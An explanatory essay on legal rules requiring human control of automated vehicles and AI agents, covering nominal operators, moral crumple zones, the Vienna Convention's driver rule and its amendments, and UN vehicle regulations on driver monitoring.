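# Nominal human-control rules for automated vehicles and AI agents, and whom they hold liable

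## What human-control rules are meant to do

A person can be legally in control of an automated system and still be unable to change what it does. For example, a law might require a human to approve each payment that a company's software makes to suppliers. The clerk who does this might see only a name, an amount and two buttons, have a few seconds for each payment, and be unable to open the invoices. If the software pays a fraudster, the clerk will be on record as having approved the payment.

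The law in this example is a human-control requirement, a legal rule that a person must operate or supervise an automated system or approve its actions. Such rules are common in real law. The international road conventions require every vehicle to have a driver, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The clerk is a nominal operator, someone the law treats as in control but who lacks effective control. The main dispute about these rules is how often they produce nominal operators, and whether that is a defect or their purpose.

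### Preventing harm and settling who answers for it

A human-control requirement can prevent harm, because a person notices and corrects the machine's mistakes. It can also settle accountability, so that an identifiable person must explain, pay or face punishment after harm occurs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other reasons why lawmakers put people into automated processes, such as protecting jobs or slowing a system down, but prevention and accountability dominate the arguments about vehicles and AI.

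Their example of the first job comes from Michigan, where the state unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and seize their tax refunds and wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still a dreadful error rate. But the figures suggest that having a person in the process can help.

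Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. Accountability depends on whether the victim can find someone who must answer for the harm. A rule can meet either standard without meeting the other. A factory worker posted beside an emergency stop button prevents injuries even if the employer, and never the worker, pays for the accidents that still happen. A law that makes a car's registered owner pay for damage no matter who was driving gives victims someone to claim against, even if the owner was at home at the time.

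There is a serious case for naming a responsible human even where that person could do little at the moment of harm. Crootof and colleagues record the worry that people may otherwise hand awkward decisions to software to escape blame for them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defends "strict moral answerability", the view that whoever sets an AI system to work owes others an account of what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This moral claim does not by itself settle who should pay. On this view, accountability also helps prevent harm, since someone who expects to answer for a system has a reason to choose a safer one, restrict it, or not use it.

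Much then depends on who the named person is. The argument fits the manager who bought the payment software and decided how it would run, but it fits the clerk poorly, because the clerk had no earlier chance to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warned in a briefing on automated decisions (EDPS (2025)) that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for what a system decides. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes are "stand-ins", there to show that somebody did something about the risk. They propose that lawmakers state which role they intend the human to play, since a person who has to correct errors needs powers that a person who merely answers for them does not.

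### Four conditions of effective control

Effective control means having the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. A person who lacks any one of these may be unable to use the other three.

Information has to arrive in a form the person can use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating AI programs answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The programs exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check how they reached the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log. Very few people would do that, even though nothing was hidden.

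A person overseeing an automated system needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act on it. They also need the competence to judge the system's behaviour and to do the task when the system cannot, and this competence can decay. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may gradually become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The mechanism is plausible because reviewing takes expertise that comes from practice, and the system now does the work that used to provide that practice.

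Authority means having both permission to intervene and the technical means to do it, and it comes in degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to make these degrees precise. It models the automated system as a program that can pause and ask a person a question. The question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs.

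- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can halt the program but cannot otherwise alter its result.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, with no fixed limit, and the person shapes the result throughout.

Their example is a route planner. It might offer one route to take or leave, or several to choose from. Or, if the user says only that they want to visit a sibling, it might ask when they are travelling and what they need to bring, and end up recommending the train. The clerk with two buttons is doing trivial monitoring, which can still be worthwhile where stopping is safe, as it usually is with a payment but may not be on a motorway. More involvement also has a drawback, because each extra query adds branches to the computation, making its course harder to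 predict and to explain afterwards.

The recent list closest to these four conditions comes from the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, whose comparison of Spanish and French law appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Silva Urdaneta requires access to relevant information, functional understanding, a real possibility of contradicting the system, and effective power to intervene. The first two correspond to information and competence, and the last two fall under authority. The list does not include time as a separate item, though nobody can contradict a system without it. Time needs separate attention because vehicles and software can act faster than people can follow.

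Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a broader standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. It has two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, so that it would change if those reasons changed. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. A designer or commander can meet the tracing condition from far away, so a system could be under meaningful human control in this sense while the person at its controls has no effective control. The four conditions cover the narrower question of whether this particular person could have changed this particular outcome.

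Their account also shows how a rule can name someone and still leave a gap in responsibility. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing then fails because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Training the commanders might help, but naming them more firmly in the rule would not.

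### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of what happens to nominal operators after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

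One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode that put the pilots in primary control and removed the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The other tried to take over, but the controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer discarded the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty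 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators pointed to a combination of causes, including the feedback the pilots received and their training, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. One typical report mentioned only far down that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish compares this with a US aviation regulation that still made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, as it had for decades, even though automation had spread control among many people.

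The pilots of Flight 447 had authority over the aircraft, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But their information was confusing, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, which is poor preparation for flying by hand in an emergency. The case is best read as one in which the pilots' control was seriously weakened but their blame was not reduced in proportion.

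The concept has limits, several of which Elish points out. Elish writes about public perception of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish also allows that a human may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". The concept describes where blame lands, but it does not show that anyone wrote the pilot rule, or any other human-control requirement, to put it there. A rule-maker who cared only about safety could have produced the same result. Showing that purpose would take other evidence, such as drafting records, or a legislature's decision to keep a rule after learning that it prevents nothing. Elish grants that holding humans accountable is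 reasonable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice, but objects to holding only the nearest human accountable.

### Levels of driving automation

In road vehicles, the split between human and machine has a standard vocabulary. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
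| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watch the road throughout and intervene whenever necessary |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within stated conditions | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does the same, and brings itself to a safe state if no one takes over | Nothing, within those conditions |
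| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The most important distinction for responsibility is between Level 2, or partial automation, and Level 3, where the vehicle has an automated driving system. At Level 3 the system normally prompts the driver to resume control (a takeover), but at Level 2 the driver has to notice the need without a prompt.

The levels describe the role the manufacturer designed the feature to fill, not how well it performs. A Level 2 car may go for hours without a mistake, but it remains a Level 2 car, and a driver who has had nothing to do in that time must still catch the next mistake. SAE's scheme is technical rather than legal. Legislatures borrow from it, but a level number does not determine who pays for a crash.

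### AI agents and approval gates

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or the world. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests. If the research leader checked every action, the agent would save no work.

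The usual compromise is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and users can stop it at any time. Passi and Singh are sceptical. They observe that developers find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, users have the authority to approve an action but little basis for deciding whether they should.

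Where to require human approval depends partly on whether an action can be undone. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue for stricter limits on irreversible steps, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation, than on drafting a message. They also stress the need to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. That number will vary with the task, and reviewers seldom choose it themselves. The choice usually belongs to the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from its developer. Deployers also decide how much time and training reviewers get and how much power they have to refuse an action.

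Baum and colleagues would have the person in charge exercise much of their control before the agent starts, when they may have plenty of time, even if they have none to intervene during the work. That person would set the agent's rules and the conditions for calling a human, then inspect the results afterward and revise the rules.

### Fault, defects and shared fault

Fault-based liability is a common kind of civil liability when an automated system injures someone. It depends on showing that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. A human-control requirement can greatly affect such a case because it helps define reasonable care. If the law requires a driver to watch the road, a driver who looked away will have trouble arguing that they took reasonable care.

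A nominal operator is not always liable. If a clerk approved a fraudulent payment without looking, but the screen would have shown nothing suspicious, the carelessness did not cause the loss. Silva Urdaneta insists that poor oversight creates no liability without causation, and adds that an operator's lack of control does not automatically transfer liability to the deployer or developer, a point that critics of human-control rules can miss. A court still has to work out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

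Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design or its warnings. The victim generally does not have to prove carelessness, but in disputes over design many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took care. Proving a defect in software can also require records that only the manufacturer holds. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, adds that contracts limiting liability help distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products do, and make victims less likely to recover compensation.

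Both kinds of liability can apply to one accident. Under shared fault, a court divides responsibility by percentage. If a bystander loses $100,000 and the court finds the operator 70% responsible and the manufacturer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. An injured operator who was partly at fault recovers less, and in some places nothing. Criminal law usually requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal liability typically depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so prosecuting a person who lacked them may be unfair and may also fail.

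## The treaty rule that every vehicle must have a driver

Many national traffic laws rest on two sentences in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8(1) reads "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and Article 8(5) reads "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle", or, if the driver has animals, to guide them. Article 8 of the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic uses almost the same words. Article 13(1) of the 1968 convention also requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands. The delegates who agreed these rules were thinking of cars, carts and herded animals, and cannot have meant the driver to take the blame for software. If the rule now has that effect, it is because of how states have since read and amended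 it.

The conventions bind states, which must bring their own traffic rules into line with them. National police and courts then apply those rules to people. Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, explains that breaking a national traffic rule can make a person liable for the resulting harm. A breach matters less in a country with a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims without looking for a liable person.

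Vellinga also counted the uses of the word "driver", which appears 30 times in the 35 articles of the 1949 text and more than 140 times in the 56 articles of the 1968 text. This is a good argument for the rule, because somebody has to perform duties such as checking that a turn is safe and be responsible for failing to, and in 1968 only a driver could do that.

### Which states the conventions bind

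The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), counted 133 states bound by at least one of the conventions. Of these, 52 were party only to the 1949 convention, 34 only to the 1968 convention, and 47 to both. The United Nations' treaty record for the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) now lists 91 parties, up from 81 in Smith's count. Germany is party only to the 1968 convention and the United States only to the 1949 one. The United Kingdom is party to both, but did not ratify the 1968 convention until 2018.

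States disagree about the obligations of a country that has joined both the 1949 and 1968 conventions. The 1968 convention replaces the 1949 one "in relations between the Contracting Parties", so the UK and Germany deal with each other under the 1968 text. Some delegates argue that the 1949 convention no longer binds any state that has ratified the 1968 one. Others reply that such a state still owes its 1949 obligations to countries that never joined the 1968 convention. On that view, the UK would still be bound by the 1949 driver rule towards the United States even if the 1968 text changed.

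This matters because the 1949 convention is harder to amend than the 1968 one. An amendment to the 1949 text needs explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, which in 2020 meant 66 of 99 governments. States have proposed amendments but never adopted one, and most specialists regard the text as practically unamendable. The UN convened the 1968 conference partly because of this problem, and the new convention treats silence as acceptance. The UN circulates a proposed amendment, which passes unless at least a third of the parties reject it, or call for a conference on it, within twelve months.

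### What makes someone a driver

Both conventions define a driver as a person who drives. A French delegate complained in 1949 that this was not a definition. The French version of the 1949 text also covers anyone who has "la maîtrise effective", which Vellinga translates as "effective control", but it does not specify how much control is enough.

National courts have had to define "driver" more specifically. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a driver is someone who sets a vehicle moving, keeps it moving, or is generally occupied with operating it or dealing with traffic. A person waiting in a traffic jam is still a driver, but usually stops being one after halting and switching off the engine. Dutch courts use a broader test, under which anyone who influences the vehicle's speed or direction by operating its controls is driving it. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is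 the driver at that moment, and a person who walks beside a car with its engine running and steers through the open window is also a driver.

Vellinga concludes from these cases that a driver makes decisions on the spot that immediately affect the vehicle's direction and speed. Nobody does this in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle while its system is driving. The manufacturer does not qualify because it makes its choices long before the journey. The conventions also appear to limit drivers to humans, since they require a permit and physical and mental fitness, which would exclude both the manufacturer and the software. The US road safety regulator once interpreted "driver" in its technical standards as "whatever (as opposed to whomever) is doing the driving", but Vellinga objects that technical standards treat the driver as a passive object, whereas the conventions give the driver rights and obligations.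 Vellinga therefore argues that the conventions need revising or reinterpreting, and prefers to build on *functioneel daderschap*, a Dutch doctrine under which a person can be legally responsible for an act that someone else physically performed.

Article 8(5), however, requires a driver to be *able* to control the vehicle, which need not mean controlling it all the time. A person who lets the car steer but could take the wheel at any moment may satisfy this duty. The wording can therefore accommodate partial automation, but the article contains no test of whether the person could take the wheel in time.

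### Three readings of Article 8

Since about 2001, the problem has been on the agenda of the UN body that administers both conventions, now called the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety. Smith identifies three interpretations that emerged there.

| Reading | Who counts as the driver | Result for automated vehicles | Need for an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate | At least some have no driver and conflict with the rule | Yes |
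| Strategic control | Also a human who can choose the destination or tell the vehicle to stop | All can have a driver | No, though states may want to clarify the point |
| Non-application | Nobody needs to, because the drafters did not contemplate automated driving | The rule does not apply to them | No, with the same qualification |

Smith suggests that the strict reading is more likely to appeal to a civil-law country that has ratified the 1968 convention, copied its provisions into national traffic law and wants deeper international integration. The strategic-control and non-application readings are more likely to appeal to a common-law country that belongs to the 1949 convention, has not copied its wording and prefers looser cooperation. Smith does not distinguish between supporters of these two readings, and warns that the whole pattern has exceptions.

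Legal tradition is probably only part of the explanation. Smith also observes that states become interested in an interpretation when it fits a solution they think they can achieve. A country bound only by the 1949 text has no realistic prospect of amending it, and so has a strong reason to conclude that no amendment is needed. A strict reading is less of a problem for a country bound only by the 1968 text, because it can get that text changed.

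The strict reading best fits the ordinary meaning of the words. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address and asks to stop at the corner is not driving the taxi. A supporter of the strategic-control reading could answer that a taxi already has a driver, whereas an automated car has no better candidate than its user. But that answer makes the vehicle lawful by treating someone who may be only a nominal operator as its driver. Whether that person then pays for a collision depends on national law, but calling them the driver is unlikely to help their case.

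The non-application reading avoids this, and it is reasonable to doubt that delegates in 1949 meant to prohibit something they had never imagined. But it leaves nobody to perform the many duties addressed to drivers until another rule covers them.

The discussion advanced because some states worried that an unresolved treaty question would delay automated vehicles, while others worried that companies would deploy the vehicles anyway and the treaty would lose its authority. Meanwhile, many governments took steps at home to allow automated driving. Those that read the treaty strictly pointed to an amendment they expected soon, or argued that the conventions exempted certain limited activities. The others treated their own laws as support for their interpretation. Smith notes that if automated driving becomes common enough, the practice could become a strong argument that it is lawful.

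### The 2016 amendment and the off switch

Driver assistance systems prompted the first change to the rule. A system that brakes or steers for the driver, even to prevent a crash, could seem to conflict with the driver's duty to be able to control the vehicle at all times. By 2012, delegates were discussing how to reconcile the convention with the UN's technical rules for driver assistance. In January 2014, Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy proposed the amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). The UN circulated a text that September, and it took effect in March 2016 as Article 8(5bis).

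The new paragraph concerns vehicle systems "which influence the way vehicles are driven". It treats such a system as compatible with the control duties in Articles 8(5) and 13(1) if the system complies with the international technical rules on its construction, fitting and use, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

Article 8(5bis) left Article 8(1) unchanged, so every vehicle still had to have a driver. It changed what counted as proof that the driver was in control. Before 2016 a court or regulator might have asked whether the driver could in fact have controlled the vehicle. Under the amendment, it is enough for the treaty that the system is approved or has an off switch. An off switch provides part of authority, one of the four conditions of effective control. It gives the driver no information about what the system is about to do, no extra time and no practice at taking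 over. A system that steers towards a barrier one second before impact can satisfy Article 8(5bis), because the driver could have switched it off.

This is defensible, because a treaty among some eighty states is a poor place to specify warning times or steering forces, and the technical rules that the paragraph refers to can contain such detail. Those rules later required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, so they matter for how carmakers designed the driver's role. The override condition has no such detail behind it. The sponsors of the 2014 proposal wanted to stop two sets of UN rules from contradicting each other. Nothing in the proposal suggests that they wanted to make drivers responsible for systems they could not manage, but the amendment left room for nominal operators.

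### The 2018 resolution

In September 2018 the Global Forum adopted by consensus a non-binding resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, which would do all the driving. The resolution recommends that automated driving systems comply with traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger to their users and everyone else on the road. It also makes recommendations to governments and to the people who use such vehicles.

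The delegates reached consensus on the resolution but disagreed about what it meant. States that thought the conventions already allowed automated driving took it as confirmation, since they saw little sense in the Forum recommending how such vehicles should behave if the treaties forbade them. States that held the strict reading voted for it as guidance to use until the treaties were amended, and denied that it endorsed anyone's interpretation.

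Some of these states were impatient because they feared that their treaty obligations would put them at a disadvantage if the technology arrived before the treaty changed. Smith reports hints that, without a timely decision, they might bypass the Forum and send an amendment to the UN Secretary-General, or leave the 1968 convention and rejoin with a reservation, a formal statement that a particular provision does not bind them. But an amendment could put states party to both conventions in an awkward position. If the 1968 driver rule had to change before automated vehicles could be lawful, the nearly identical 1949 rule, which nobody could change, would seem to forbid them.

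### Article 34bis and the use of "deemed"

The solution is a new Article 34bis, set out in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts these negotiations. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland submitted the proposal to the Forum. Under the article, the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that meets two conditions.

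- The system must comply with domestic technical regulations for vehicles and with any international vehicle rules that apply.
- It must also comply with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate.

An automated driving system is one that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. This means doing all the real-time work of driving, including monitoring the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. A partially automated car does not qualify, because its driver has to monitor the road, and the sponsors state that Article 34bis does not cover the assistance systems in Article 8(5bis). A Level 3 car qualifies only while its system is driving.

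To deem something true is to treat it as true for a legal purpose without deciding whether it is. States that read the driver rule strictly could accept Article 34bis as an exception that treats a driverless vehicle as if it had a driver, while states that read the rule more flexibly could accept the article as confirmation that automated vehicles had complied all along. Neither side had to concede, and a state party to the 1949 convention could keep its view that the 1949 text needed no change. Smith calls the ambiguity deliberate and says it preserved the Forum's consensus and let members stop arguing about whether automated vehicles were legal and discuss the conditions for operating them safely.

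The British government took the flexible position. In the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, it told Parliament that both conventions already left enough room for the safe use of automated vehicles and that the change was "merely clarificatory". This reading suited the government because the Crown dependencies and overseas territories are outside the UK's membership of the 1968 convention and remain under older treaties, including the 1949 one. If automated vehicles had needed the exception in Article 34bis, they would have had no such exception in those places.

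The UN circulated the text under the easier amendment procedure in January 2021. Too few states objected during the next twelve months to block it, and the article came into force on 14 July 2022. The Department for Transport describes it as the first binding international law on automated vehicles.

The final sentence of Article 34bis limits the exemption to the territory of the state whose technical and operating rules the vehicle satisfies. A car that may lawfully drive itself in one country therefore needs a driver as soon as it enters a neighbouring country that has no such legislation. The sponsors explained that no state should have to accept automated driving, or take action to prevent it, merely because another state allows it. States probably would not have agreed to the amendment without this limit, since the convention also governs how they admit foreign vehicles, and a general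 exemption might have let the most permissive country set the standard for its neighbours.

Article 34bis removes the treaty's requirement for a driver during automated driving but does not assign the driver's duties to anyone else. According to the Department for Transport, each country can decide, in line with its own law, how to ensure that someone or something still fulfils those duties. Several national statutes have since assigned them to companies or to new categories of user. A state could also satisfy the article with operating legislation that keeps the human responsible throughout, even for what the system does, so the treaty still allows a state to create a nominal operator.

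It is also unclear how much attention the person behind the wheel must pay. A 2006 amendment to the 1968 convention restricts activities other than driving, but Smith points out that its language versions differ. In English the driver must "minimize" them, in French the driver "must avoid" them, and the Russian version uses only "should". In 2017 the Forum identified some circumstances in which other activities were acceptable, and in 2021 nine countries proposed a further resolution on what people may do while an automated system is driving. Whether someone may read email in a Level 3 car therefore depends mostly on national law.

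### The technical rules of June 2026

Article 34bis refers to international vehicle rules, but none covered automated driving in general until the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted some on 24 June 2026. This second UN body deals with how vehicles are built and approved, while the Global Forum deals with how people behave in traffic. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that delegates approved identical sets of requirements in two votes, because two different agreements cover overlapping groups of countries.

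| | UN regulation | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Recognition abroad | A vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks | None; each country decides for itself |
| How it takes effect | Automatically, unless enough parties object | Through each country's own rulemaking |

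The UN regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July, and parties have six months from the UN's notice to object (United Nations, 2026). Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, so the forecast of "roughly one month" in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was too early for this regulation. The global technical regulation depends on action by each country, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). China has said that its national regulation will follow the global text but add more detailed provisions.

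Both instruments rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than vehicle rules usually do. A manufacturer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with specific claims and evidence, that its system is safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road trials. An approval authority reviews the case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the global one. The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. After sale, it must monitor and report its vehicles' performance, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

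This approach makes sense because traffic produces more situations than any list of tests can contain, and a manufacturer that knows the test can design for it. But a safety case is only as reliable as the people who examine it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An error by one authority could therefore spread to every country that recognises its approval. Monitoring in service should catch some of these errors, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

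The important change for responsibility is that the 2026 rules place continuing duties on manufacturers, though without calling them drivers. These duties are roughly the kind Smith had in mind in 2020, when he suggested that a future instrument could place obligations directly on the companies behind automated vehicles. Those companies would supervise, update and maintain their systems so closely that they would in a sense be driving. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. All these rules set conditions for approving a vehicle and do not determine who compensates a victim. The recorded data could help a court establish whether the human or the system was driving, provided the victim can obtain it.

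The rules exclude assisted driving, so the person supervising a Level 2 car is still subject to Article 8(5) and the off-switch test of Article 8(5bis). Approval of a vehicle abroad does not permit it to drive itself, because Article 34bis separately requires compliance with local operating legislation. China and the United States have the largest robotaxi fleets, with about 8,000 vehicles between them in 2025, but neither country belongs to the 1968 convention or the 1958 agreement.

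A follow-up working group on the technical rules is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes safety cases and in-service monitoring. Delegates expect to vote in March 2027 on a guidance document for interpreting the rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA welcomed the rules on behalf of motoring organisations, but called them the start of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

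### The unfinished instrument on automated vehicles in traffic

Progress on the traffic side has been slower. Some states had long wanted a separate convention for automated vehicles, which could make the 2018 recommendations binding without reopening the old texts. But Smith argued that, for states with the strict reading, a new treaty would change their existing obligations only if every party to the old one joined it.

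The Global Forum nevertheless set up a group of experts to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. Under UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022), the group would first assess which road safety problems an international instrument could address to complement the 1949 and 1968 conventions. It would then recommend what type of instrument to adopt and what it should cover, and finally draft an initial set of provisions by May 2023. The programme allowed for postponement and acknowledged that the technology was at an early stage.

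The timetable for the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) shows that the group was still meeting on 9 December 2025, more than two and a half years after the original target for its first provisions. The choice of instrument matters because a resolution would again leave each state free to interpret its existing obligations, while a binding convention could specify the duties of the person in an automated vehicle and of the company behind it, at least for the states that joined.

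## How the driver requirement shaped vehicle design

Regulators and carmakers had to turn the treaty duty to be able to control a vehicle into switches, sensors and warnings, because the duty itself specifies no equipment. They did this mostly through UN technical regulations that set the conditions for selling a car. The simplest requirement is that the driver can override the car. Later rules require the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away, so it requires the car to check only that someone is available to take over.

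| Rule | What the car or the test measures | First warning | If the driver ignores it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override or off switch | The effort needed to overrule the system | None | Nothing | Information, time and competence |
| Regulation 79 (lane keeping) | Hands on the wheel | After 15 seconds without hands | An alarm at 30 seconds; the steering help ends within another 30 | Information and competence |
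| Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Hands and direction of gaze | After about 5 seconds of looking away | Stronger alerts, then a controlled stop | Understanding, competence, and whether there is time to act |
| Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Presence, seat belt and signs of being awake | When those signs lapse for 30 seconds | A takeover demand, then a stop, normally at least 10 seconds later | Competence, and whether 10 seconds is enough |

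### Hands on the wheel

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, includes limits on the force a driver needs to override the car's steering. An amendment published by UNECE caps this force at 50 newtons for emergency steering, which swerves the car to avoid a collision. That is roughly the force needed to lift a five-kilogram bag, and an engineer can check it with a gauge. The limit secures part of the driver's authority over the car, but a car can meet it whether the driver is alert or asleep.

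Lane-keeping systems may steer for hours, so Regulation 79 also requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Many cars use a sensor in the steering column that detects the slight resistance of a hand, while others have a wheel that senses touch. The first warning is a picture of hands on a steering wheel. If the driver does not respond, part of the picture turns red, an alarm sounds, and the system eventually switches off.

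Switching off the steering assistance makes sense as a penalty, because a driver who wants the help will put their hands back on the wheel. But it would leave a driver who has fainted in a moving car that no longer steers itself. Many carmakers therefore add a function that stops the car, and later versions of the regulation cover such functions.

A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can act sooner, but may still be reading a message, and a weight hung from the wheel can fool some sensors. The approval tests focus on the equipment. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* would end the high-speed test as soon as the car displays its hands-off warning, because the low-speed test already covers the full sequence. This is a reasonable way to test the warning, but it doesn't show how a real driver would respond.

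### Eyes on the road

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", a category of partial automation. A car approved under it must monitor where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing, which usually requires a camera facing the driver.

At 130 km/h a car travels about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first warning, so a driver can miss a lot. If the limit were much shorter, drivers would be warned each time they checked mirrors or side roads, and they might learn to ignore the warnings. The camera also cannot establish what the driver has understood. Someone may look straight at a stationary lorry and assume that the car is about to brake for it.

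*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, reports that UN delegates endorsed new standards in January 2026 that let a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. A further proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways without asking drivers to hold the wheel.

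Under the older rules, a driver typically started an automated lane change by using the indicator, which worked much like an approval gate. When the car starts a manoeuvre itself, a driver who disagrees must notice it and stop it. The driver has the same authority over the car in both cases, but much less time to use it in the second.

### Permission to look away

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021. It allows a car to drive itself on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited this to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

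The driver does not have to watch the road, but does have to stay in the seat, belted and awake. The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. When it approaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving while the driver responds. If the driver doesn't respond, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must also handle an imminent collision without relying on the driver.

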